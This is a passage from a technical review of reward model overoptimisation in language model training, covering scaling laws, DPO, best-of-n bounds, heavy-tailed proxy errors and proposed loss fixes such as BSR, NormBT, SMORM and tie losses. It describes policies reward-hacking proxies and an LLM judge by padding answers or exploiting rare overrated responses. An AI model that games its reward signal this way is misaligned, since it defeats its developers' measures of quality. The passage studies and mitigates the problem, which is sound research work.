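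More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes hardly beat chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Guessing gives 0.693. The researchers suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would resist optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

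Policy size affected over-optimisation less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy does not always make the gold reward fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the average gold reward is then

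s · (variance of gold) / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward raises the gold reward by two thirds of a point. The gold reward rises more slowly because the policy is partly selected for noise, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

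They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the policy to responses unlike the training data, where the relation between proxy and gold no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length even when more text adds nothing. On this reading, α reflects how much optimisation selects for noise, and β reflects how inaccurate the proxy is on unfamiliar responses. That would explain why β falls as proxies grow. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, since the experiment did not separate the two causes.

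### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO trains a policy directly on preference data, without a fixed reward model to exploit, but the policy still overoptimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods that replace its logistic loss. IPO uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin, and SLiC uses a loss that falls to zero once the margin is large enough. For each method they tried seven values of β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries.

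For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was low, which let the policy move far from the reference policy, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then declined. The smallest policies overoptimised almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation, and its largest policy showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the curves, but win rates still fell.

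The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula if the curve starts from zero, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but don't identify its exact shape.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked how often each policy's implied reward, β log(π/q), ranked held-out pairs correctly. Among policies of the same size, neither this accuracy nor the training loss had a discernible relation to the win rate. They trace the problem to responses that are absent from the data, whose probability the DPO loss leaves undetermined, as the example with y* showed. An ordinary reward model also gives such responses arbitrary scores, but these have no effect until a policy starts producing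 the responses during training, whereas in DPO the scores are already part of the policy.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The curves fitted in 2022 did not establish how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, m. Aouad and colleagues studied this in September 2026 with a larger version of the experiment. Their gold model was Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies with the Bradley-Terry loss on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts.

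The highest gold reward that each proxy could reach grew linearly with √(log m). For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log m, 80.3% for √m and 57.1% for m. With noisy labels, log m fitted slightly better, and √(log m) was clearly the better fit only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when the researchers reweighted the samples by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the optimal KL-regularised policy. In all cases, increasing m brought steeply diminishing returns.

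They derive the formula from a simple model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to the average gain in gold reward:

- A policy with KL divergence K from the starting policy can gain at most σ√(2K), whatever it knows.
- The m comparisons mention at most 2m responses, and say nothing about any other. If a share p of responses suits a new prompt, about 2pm of the compared ones are usable. The best of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pm)) on average.

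With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to only 4.7σ. Optimisation is useful until the two limits meet, at a divergence of K ≈ log(pm). The divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to log n − 1 for large n, so a developer can increase n roughly in proportion to m.

The model explains why gold reward is limited better than it explains why gold reward falls. To show that a policy can come close to the limits, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given the data. Optimising this proxy can't lower the average gold reward, because the proxy's average score always equals it. A real proxy is overconfident about some responses, which the model leaves out. The model also assumes that a comparison gives no information about other responses, whereas a neural network generalises across responses. In the experiment,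 m grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, so the result may be due as much to the variety of prompts as to the number of comparisons.

### A low comparison loss and a bad policy

Errors on rare responses hardly affect the comparison loss, but selection can make those responses common. Suppose q's responses to a prompt are of three kinds:

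| Kind | Share under q | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The proxy is exactly right about 99.9% of responses and puts only 0.2% of random pairs in the wrong order. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry model, its average loss exceeds the lowest possible value by about 0.0002, which no ordinary test set would detect. But best-of-n sampling returns a flawed response whenever the draws include one:

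| n | Chance of a flawed response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.81 |
| 37 | 3.6% | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

The average true reward peaks at n = 37. Increasing n up to that point mostly raises the chance of finding an excellent response, but increasing it further mostly raises the chance of finding a flawed one.

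In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove general results of this kind. They take the proxy as given and assume that its scores and the true rewards lie in a fixed range. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error over draws from q (0.001 in the example). Best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under q, so the mean squared error over the selected responses is at most nε², and the average error is at most √(nε²). At n = 1,000 this last bound equals 1, the whole range of rewards in the example, so it gives no guarantee.

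A small n has its own cost, since the draws may contain nothing good. This depends on coverage, which measures how readily q produces the responses of a better policy π*:

C = average of π*(y|x)/q(y|x) over responses y from π*.

If π* gives only excellent responses, in the same proportions as q, each is 10 times as likely as under q, so C = 10. The regret is how far the selected response's true reward falls below π*'s on average. For best-of-n sampling, Huang and colleagues bound the regret by the sum of a term that shrinks like C/n, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and a term that grows like √(nε²). With the best choice of n, this bound shrinks like ε^(2/3) as the proxy improves.

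They also prove that any method of choosing a response from q's samples and the proxy's scores has regret of at least √(Cε²)/4 in some cases. With C = 100 and ε² = 0.001, that is 0.08. The method has only the proxy's scores to go on, so it cannot distinguish an excellent rare response from an overrated one. This lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε, much faster than ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the two rates give 0.001 and 0.01.

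Best-of-n sampling can match the faster rate if the ratio π*/q is moderate for every response, not just on average. Otherwise it misses that rate even with the best n, because n controls both how many good candidates are sampled and how far the policy can drift. A sampler that is pessimistic about rare responses avoids this problem and matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

These are worst-case results. ε² is an error in the scores themselves, while comparisons only determine differences between scores. This matters little here, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change which response wins, and one can choose the constant that minimises the error.

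### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

The KL penalty in the standard objective is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in a separate set of reinforcement learning runs, it only stopped optimisation earlier. At a given divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy rewards but not measurably higher gold rewards. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

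*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0, as 1/t³ does. Extreme errors are then rare, but not so rare that a policy exploiting them must have a large KL divergence.

To see this, suppose that the starting policy has an average proxy score of zero and exceeds a high score t with probability 1/t³. Construct a new policy that does so with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Scores above t occurring with probability 10/t contribute at least 10 to the average. The cost in KL divergence is about (10/t) · log(10t²), which goes to zero as t grows. If the tail is exponential instead, with probability exp(−t), the same construction has a cost that approaches 10:

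| t | New chance of a score above t | KL divergence, tail 1/t³ | KL divergence, tail exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

With the heavy tail, the policy at t = 10,000 raises its average proxy score by 10 while staying almost identical to the starting policy. Its true reward also barely changes, provided that the true reward has a light tail. The same is possible for gains larger than 10, so for any β some policy earns an arbitrarily high penalised reward with almost no gain in true reward.

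Such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow large, in which case real improvement is still possible. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the proxy reward is already large, the most effective way to raise it further under this constraint is to make the policy's rare exploits more extreme, which makes its ordinary answers worse.

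Selection by score leads to the same problem. Suppose the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy score adds an independent error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. The true reward averages about 1.1 among responses with a proxy score above 4. The average falls to 0.3 for scores above 10 and 0.03 for scores above 100, because a score that high is almost certainly due to a very large error. Independent noise can therefore produce both the rise and the fall of an overoptimisation curve if its tail is heavy.

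If the error and the true reward both have light tails and are independent, the result is much better. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true reward then grows without limit as β goes to zero, assuming that the true reward has no upper bound. Independence is essential here. In their counterexample, the true reward is again normal with variance 1. The proxy is exact except for responses with true rewards between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. This error is unbiased and has a light tail. But a proxy score above 6 comes from a truly excellent response about once in a billion draws, and from a middling one about once in 800. However hard one selects, the true reward approaches 1 and goes no higher. (The paper gives the limit as 0, which doesn't follow from its assumptions, but the point stands.)

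#### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that output the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, about the same as best-of-n sampling with n = 1.7 million, and would raise its average score by less than 0.03.

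So these reward models don't seem vulnerable to the construction above, at least with the search method used. Their light-tailed scores also suggest light-tailed errors, but don't prove it. However, OpenAI did see overoptimisation against smaller proxies, which wouldn't happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think these errors probably depended on the true reward, in that the features that fool a proxy also make a response worse. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

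### What a learned gold model can miss

A gold model is itself a reward model fitted to human choices, with errors of its own. One prompt in the experiment of Gao and colleagues was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As n grew, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked these answers, among others:

| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
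| 100 | A tornado, described as a swirling cloud | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled to look for fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets in water and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scores the pothole higher than the sponge, even though the sponge is the right answer to the riddle. The gold score rose when the number of samples increased from 10 to 30,000. One riddle is little evidence about the averages, but it shows that the gold score can rise when a person would see no improvement.

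Errors that the proxy and the gold model share are worse, because they never appear in the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues note that reward models correlate substantially with each other, and theirs were all based on GPT-3 models. A policy that exploits a shared weakness, such as overrating confident answers, would raise both scores. The gold curve may therefore peak too late or fall too little. The set-up also removes every difference between what labellers choose and what people want. A gold model's labels always fit a single set of scores, while human preferences may not.

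Human labellers' judgements showed the same rise and fall in the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, so the pattern does not depend on a learned gold model. It can also be checked on mathematics problems, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. Huang and colleagues used an existing reward model for best-of-n sampling on grade-school problems. As n increased, accuracy rose at first and eventually declined, while the proxy reward stayed high.

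In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning with a stronger policy. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems. The reward came from a judge, a smaller Gemini model that read each solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The share of favourable votes kept rising during training, but the policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also matched the true answers less and less often. The policy was capable of higher accuracy, since it reached 77.3% when trained on the true answers instead. It learned to hack the reward faster when the judge was weaker.

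This judge was a general language model following instructions and had not been fitted to preferences, so its decline is only indirect evidence about Bradley-Terry reward models. The decline does show that a judge can be exploited even when its task has a definite right answer. Checking only that answer also misses errors, because a faulty derivation that happens to end in the right number counts as a success.

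## Can the conditional loss be changed to resist exploitation?

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores or limit their spread. Either weakness could let a few responses score far too high. Developers have tried to fix this without modelling how responses are generated, by combining several reward models, adding a term to the loss or changing its target.

### Ensembles and shared errors

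An early fix leaves the loss unchanged but trains several reward models on the same comparisons and gives each response the average or the lowest of their scores. Taking the lowest is a rough version of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues proposed, since the models should agree where the data determine a score and disagree elsewhere. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* argued for ensembles in 2023.

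An ensemble helps more when its members make different errors. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain kind of flawed response. If their errors are independent, all three overrate it only 0.1% of the time, and otherwise the lowest score reflects the flaw. If they share the error, all three overrate it 10% of the time.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models trained on the same data make partly different errors, since optimising against one did not raise the score from another. Ensembles reduced overoptimisation, and they generalised better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. But even with different pretraining seeds, some kinds of reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors. This is expected if the errors come from the data.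 For example, when longer answers usually win the training comparisons, every member can learn to reward length.

### Keeping the scores centred

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, look for the problem in the network's internal representations. (This is not the group behind EPA.) A reward model's score is the product of three quantities:

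r(x, y) = ‖w‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ · cos ψ,

where w holds the weights of the final scoring layer, h is the representation that the layer receives, and ψ is the angle between them. The length of w stayed close to its initial value of 1 during training, so the loss could widen margins only by changing h. The distance between the representations of chosen and rejected responses did grow steadily, and it became very large for some pairs. The researchers conclude that too much variation in ‖h‖ is the main cause of overoptimisation.

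The growing distances are better supported than this conclusion. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the plotted norms lie between about 174 and 186. A score is proportional to the norm, so this variation changes it by only a few per cent, and large differences in score would have to come mostly from the angle.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty on the average score in each training batch:

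L = L_BT + λ · (average of r over all chosen and rejected responses in the batch)².

Suppose a batch contains two pairs, one scored 10 and −10 and the other 1 and −1. The average is zero, so there is no penalty. If the first pair scored 12 and 8 instead, the average would be 5 and the penalty 25λ. The penalty pushes every score in the batch by the same amount, so it doesn't directly shrink the margin within any pair. It pulls the average score toward zero, and because batches are random, it also discourages average scores that vary from prompt to prompt.

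The paper also claims that BSR restrains individual extreme scores. The gradient printed in the paper does push each score towards zero in proportion to its size, but it belongs to a different penalty, on the average squared score. That penalty would be 50.5λ for the first batch above, not zero. Fan and colleagues used a penalty of this kind when they trained on web text.

#### Four kinds of unfamiliar data

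Hong and colleagues tested BSR by training reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback comparisons, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. The test prompts were either those used in training or new ones, and the responses came either from the 17 language models behind the training data or from four others. When both the prompts and the response sources were familiar, they measured accuracy on pairs. For the other three combinations they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the reward model ranks four responses exactly as the gold model does and −1 if it reverses the order.

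The researchers tried three other losses. A hinge loss stops rewarding increases in the margin once it is large enough. A normalised loss divides each margin by √(r_c² + r_r²), where r_c and r_r are the chosen and rejected scores. The third loss adds −log σ(r_c) − log σ(−r_r) to the Bradley-Terry loss, and they expected it to make the problem worse. The table shows the results for these losses, averaged over four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

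| Loss | Familiar prompts and sources (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New sources (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 83.8% | 0.671 | 0.571 | 0.565 |
| With BSR | 84.0% | 0.682 | 0.581 | 0.580 |
| Hinge | 83.6% | 0.667 | 0.569 | 0.562 |
| Normalised | 81.0% | 0.622 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| With separate logistic terms | 82.9% | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.539 |

Whichever loss was used, reward models degraded more on responses from new sources than on new prompts. This matters for exploitation because a policy being optimised is itself a new source of responses. BSR beat the plain loss in 15 of the 16 comparisons but closed little of the gap.

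Two properties of the normalised loss may explain why it did worst. The normalised margin cannot exceed √2, so the predicted probability never exceeds 0.80, however clear the preference. Doubling all the scores also leaves the loss unchanged, so it does not limit their size.

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two of the 3-billion-parameter reward models. The gold reward stopped improving in the second half of training with the plain model, but kept rising with the BSR model.

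#### Subtle differences and shorter answers

For a larger test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 80,000 curated comparisons from the Skywork project and evaluated it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences. The first row of the table gives the results for Skywork's own published model.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
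| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

BSR trades accuracy on easy pairs for accuracy on hard ones and leaves overall accuracy unchanged. The trade may be worthwhile, since RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs correlates best with the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly correlates with it.

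Policies trained against the first and third of these models differed most in the length of their answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the average answer fell from 2,180 to 1,337 characters, while the length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.41% to 9.02%. The paper reports this rise as a 7% gain, which is relative. The absolute gain is 0.6 percentage points, and the standard error of a win rate near 9% on 805 prompts is about 1 point. The drop in length is the clearer result, and it suggests that padding earned the policy less reward, though the paper does not explain why centring the scores should have that effect.

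BSR did less well in an independent test. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) added it to a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and the model's average accuracy on RewardBench went from 72.25% to 72.23%.

### Pairs that dominate training

Xie and colleagues also start from the distance between representations, but they ask what it does to each update. For the scoring layer, the size of the Bradley-Terry gradient on one pair is exactly

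(1 − σ(r_c − r_r)) · ‖h_c − h_r‖,

where h_c and h_r are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The first factor measures how wrong the prediction is. The second has nothing to do with the error. For the rest of the network, the researchers derive an upper bound that is also proportional to the distance, assuming that the representations change smoothly with the weights. When they grouped RewardBench pairs with similar score differences, the measured gradients did grow with distance.

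Suppose the reward model gives each response in two pairs a 0.5 probability of being preferred. One pair is a refusal and a harmful answer, whose representations are 10 units apart. The other is a correct program and a copy with one bug, whose representations are 1 unit apart. The gradients have sizes 5 and 0.5, so the first pair has ten times the influence on the update. In RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients on average.

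The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / ‖h_c − h_r‖,

where μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches. With μ = 5.5 in the example, the weights are 0.55 and 5.5, and both gradients have size 2.75. This does not make the two pairs learn equally fast. A step on the scoring layer changes a pair's margin in proportion to the gradient times the distance, so the first pair's margin initially moves 100 times as much as the second's under the plain loss and still 10 times as much under NormBT.

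The weight is the same whichever response wins, so it has the same effect as collecting some pairs more often than others. Like a change in q, it moves the optimum only if the network cannot fit every preference probability. The weight also affects the trained model when training stops early, as it usually does.

The researchers trained reward models on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons each and tested them on RewardBench:

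| Base model and training data | Reasoning, plain | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, plain | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

The gains are largest where the theory predicts. On RM-Bench, one of these models gained 3.0 points on hard pairs and lost 0.8 on easy ones, a milder version of BSR's trade-off. Without the running average, the Gemma model's average score on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.8%, well below its score with the plain loss.

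NormBT also risks giving more weight to noisy labels. It gives more weight to pairs of responses that are close together, whether they differ by one decisive error or are equally good and the labeller's choice was close to random. The paper mostly sets this risk aside by assuming well-curated data.

The researchers tested the models under optimisation using best-of-n sampling, with up to 402 draws on 1,000 prompts. Responses picked by the NormBT model had higher gold scores than those picked by the plain model, and adding NormBT to three variants of the loss improved each of them. However, the gold model was trained on the same collection of feedback as the proxies, so the test would not reveal errors they share.

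### Learning attributes alongside preferences

A reward model that learns only which response won has no reason to represent why it won. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, add a second task, predicting separate ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Their method, SMORM, puts two linear layers on one shared network. One produces the usual score r and the other a list of predicted ratings. The loss is

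L = L_BT + average of ‖predicted ratings − actual ratings‖².

The method is "joint" only in that it trains two tasks together, since both take the responses as given.

The theoretical link between the tasks has several parts. One theorem gives a lower bound on the average predicted rating:

average predicted rating ≥ c · r(x, y) − ε,

where c is non-negative if the ratings and the preferences point in broadly the same direction. Zhang and colleagues infer that a response with a high score must also be reasonably good on the individual attributes, which would make the score harder to exploit. But the theorem assumes bounded features, so both sides of the inequality are bounded, and it always holds for a large enough ε. It is informative only when ε is small, and its statement does not say when that is. The bound also concerns predicted ratings, so a response that deceives both layers satisfies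 it.

Another result connects errors in scores to errors in preferences. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so an error of 0.4 in a score difference changes the predicted probability by at most 0.1. A second theorem states that, with enough data, training both tasks together gives more accurate scores than training either alone, assuming that a single set of network weights is right for both. Under that assumption, the ratings help by providing more data about the same weights, much as a correct joint model gains from data that the conditional objective ignores.

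The experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers trained reward models on Skywork comparisons and HelpSteer2 attribute ratings, then optimised policies on prompts from Unified-Feedback, a different distribution. A 7-billion-parameter gold model judged the results. With 2-billion-parameter models, the alternatives each failed in some way:

- ODIN, which separates quality from length, gained slightly under best-of-n sampling, but its gold reward fell during reinforcement learning.
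- A method that adds a text-generation loss did the reverse.
- Two separately trained models, one for preferences and one for ratings, gave a steadily rising gold reward when their scores were averaged, but did worse than the plain preference model under best-of-n sampling.

SMORM's gold reward rose in both settings and ended highest. Using only the preference score worked about as well as averaging it with the ratings, so the benefit seems to come from what the shared network learned. In the same test with 7-billion-parameter reward models, the plain loss no longer showed clear reward hacking, although SMORM still did better.

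SMORM, trained on 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 rated responses, averaged 71.0% on RewardBench, compared with 64.2% for the plain loss and 65.2% for an ensemble of three. Neither of those used the ratings, so part of the gain may come from the additional labels rather than from how SMORM combines them. The comparison with two separately trained models is fairer because they had both kinds of data.

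### Ties between good responses

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) changes the targets of the conditional loss, and works on generated video rather than text. Annotators judge one video at a time and mark it as a pass or a fail based on faults such as deformed bodies and impossible motion. The researchers then pair passes with fails, often across prompts, and train with the Bradley-Terry loss.

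Such pairs say nothing about how passes should score relative to one another. If a few of them share some irrelevant feature, the reward model can score them far above the rest at no cost, and a policy will head for that feature. The remedy is to add pairs of two passes and label them as ties, with the loss

−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the difference between their scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ = 0. At Δ = 3 it is 1.55, and the pull back towards zero has a strength of 0.45. That pull approaches 0.5 as the gap widens, whereas the pull from an ordinary pair fades once the winner is well ahead. An isolated high score therefore meets steady resistance, provided that the video is in the training data.

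The researchers trained a reward model on 350,000 ordinary pairs and 150,000 ties between passes, then used it to train the video generator HunyuanVideo. They judged the generator with a benchmark of how faithfully it renders people and a separate reward model for motion quality.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
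| Ordinary pairs only | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| With ties between passes | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |
| With ties between passes and between fails | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| With ties between passes and a pass/fail loss | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.12 |

Ties between passes hardly changed accuracy but clearly improved the generator. Ties between fails removed the benefit, probably because one failed video can be much worse than another. (That version also used a slightly different loss.)

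The training algorithm calculates each video's advantage by subtracting the average score of its group of eight and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven videos score the same and one scores higher, the higher one's advantage is 2.6 whether it leads by 10 points or by 0.1. Merely shrinking the gaps between good videos would therefore change nothing. The ties must have changed the relative spacing of the scores, and the researchers did observe smaller advantages for top-ranked videos. For the same reason, a smaller margin between passes and fails cannot by itself explain why the pass/fail loss did harm, although Lian and colleagues offer that explanation.

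Ties suit faults that are either present or absent. The researchers advise against them when one passing response may still be better than another, as is usual for written answers. Forcing two chosen responses to a question to have the same score would erase differences that the policy should learn from.

### What a joint objective would add

Like the joint objective, several of these repairs limit the level or spread of the scores. BSR centres them, and ties between passes from different prompts pull good samples towards a common level. But fixing the level of the scores is clearly not enough to make a reward model better, and how the limit works also matters. The separate logistic terms that Hong and colleagues tested have the same formula as noise-contrastive estimation, with rejected responses in place of draws from q, and they did worse than the plain loss in all 16 comparisons. The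 pass/fail loss in the video experiments also has this form. Neither result shows what would happen with negatives drawn from q.

Rare responses also affect the joint objective differently from BSR, because the joint objective averages exp r, while BSR averages r. The gibberish response E, with a probability of one in a million and a score of 15, made up more than half of the partition function. It would add only 0.000015 to the average score over q and about 0.0002 to the average squared score. A penalty on either average would therefore do almost nothing about E, even if it covered everything q can produce.

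In practice, BSR, NormBT, SMORM and the win-tie loss act only on responses in the training data, so like the plain loss they can lower E's score only through shared weights. An ensemble can give E a low score without being trained on it, but only if its members score E differently. RRM's added pairs include responses from elsewhere, but only ones that people wrote or sampled for other prompts.

The best-of-n tests would hardly have registered an error like E either, since only about 0.04% of sets of 402 draws would contain it.

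## Are generatively trained reward models harder to exploit?

A direct test would train the same network on the same comparisons, once with each objective, and then optimise a policy against each of the two reward models. A limited search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that does this. Pukdee and colleagues compare the two objectives only in theory. Methods such as NCA and EPA have losses closer to the joint objective, but they train a policy directly, so there is no separate reward model to exploit.

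Four studies are more relevant because each trains an explicit reward model with something other than the plain Bradley-Terry loss. None fits the joint model p_r, so each addresses only part of the question.

### A classifier that judges one response at a time

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, start from what optimisation needs. They call a reward order-consistent if it ranks any two responses as the true reward does:

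(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) · (r_true(x₁, y₁) − r_true(x₂, y₂)) > 0.

Such a reward may widen or narrow the gaps between the responses' true rewards without changing their order, so best-of-n sampling will still pick the same response. The optimal KL-regularised policy may differ, because it depends on the size of the gaps.

They also prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the labels mostly recovers the true order, but the guarantee is weak. In one case, the theorem requires the model to agree with 99.75% of the labels, and labellers to be right at least 97.3% of the time on practically every pair, to guarantee that the model orders about 75% of pairs correctly.

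If only order matters, the Bradley-Terry loss is one option among several. Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier that ignores the pairing. Each response gets the label 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost, and the classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and that response alone. With s as the classifier's log-odds, the loss on a pair is

−log σ(s(x, y_c)) − log σ(−s(x, y_r)).

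The ideal score follows from Bayes' rule. Every comparison supplies one winner and one loser, so the two classes are equally common for each prompt. The probability that a given response is a winner is then

w(x, y) = p_+(y|x) / (p_+(y|x) + p_−(y|x)),

and its log-odds are

s(x, y) = log(w / (1 − w)) = log(p_+(y|x) / p_−(y|x)).

This is the same density ratio that an independent generative model computes by fitting p_+ and p_− separately. The classifier learns the ratio without modelling either distribution, so it combines a generative target with discriminative training.

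With ordinary pairwise labelling, both candidates come from q, so p_+ and p_− add up to 2q and the joint model's ratio p_+/q equals 2w. Both rewards are thus functions of w, the share of its comparisons that a response wins:

| Share of comparisons won | Joint model, log(p_+/q) | Classifier, log(p_+/p_−) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.68 | 4.60 |
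| 99.9% | 0.69 | 6.91 |

The joint reward approaches a ceiling of log 2, which gives it some protection against exploitation that the classifier's reward lacks. At β = 0.1, optimizing the joint reward increases the probability of a response that wins 99% of its comparisons, relative to one that wins half, by a factor of 926. Optimizing the classifier's reward increases it by a factor of about 10²⁰. Training the classifier also doesn't change the reward of the gibberish response E, because E appears among neither the winners nor the losers.

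Sun and colleagues prove that if people choose by Luce's rule, the classifier's ideal score is at least the Bradley-Terry reward r minus a constant, the logarithm of the rivals' average strength. In the example with responses A, B and C, that constant is log 1.6 = 0.47. Response C must therefore score at least 1.39 − 0.47 = 0.92, and it scores 0.99. Because the bound only rules out scores that are too low, it doesn't prevent exploitation, which comes from scores that are too high.

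### Twelve thousand small reward models

Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in more than 12,000 runs. They tested every combination of six language models, two sets of prompts (one about helpfulness, one about harmlessness), three ways of sampling responses, six levels of label noise, four dataset sizes, three kinds of reward model and five random seeds. They could do this many runs because the reward models were tiny. Gemma 2B, a small language model, turned each response into a fixed list of numbers, and a three-layer network or a set of decision trees scored the response from those numbers. Each run took less than half an hour on a single processor core.

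A published reward model served as the gold model and also simulated the labellers, choosing the better of two responses with probability σ(b · gap), where the gap is the difference between their gold scores. Raising b from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. To test each trained model, the researchers drew 500 responses to each of about 2,300 new prompts, picked the response it scored highest for each prompt, and recorded how much the gold reward improved.

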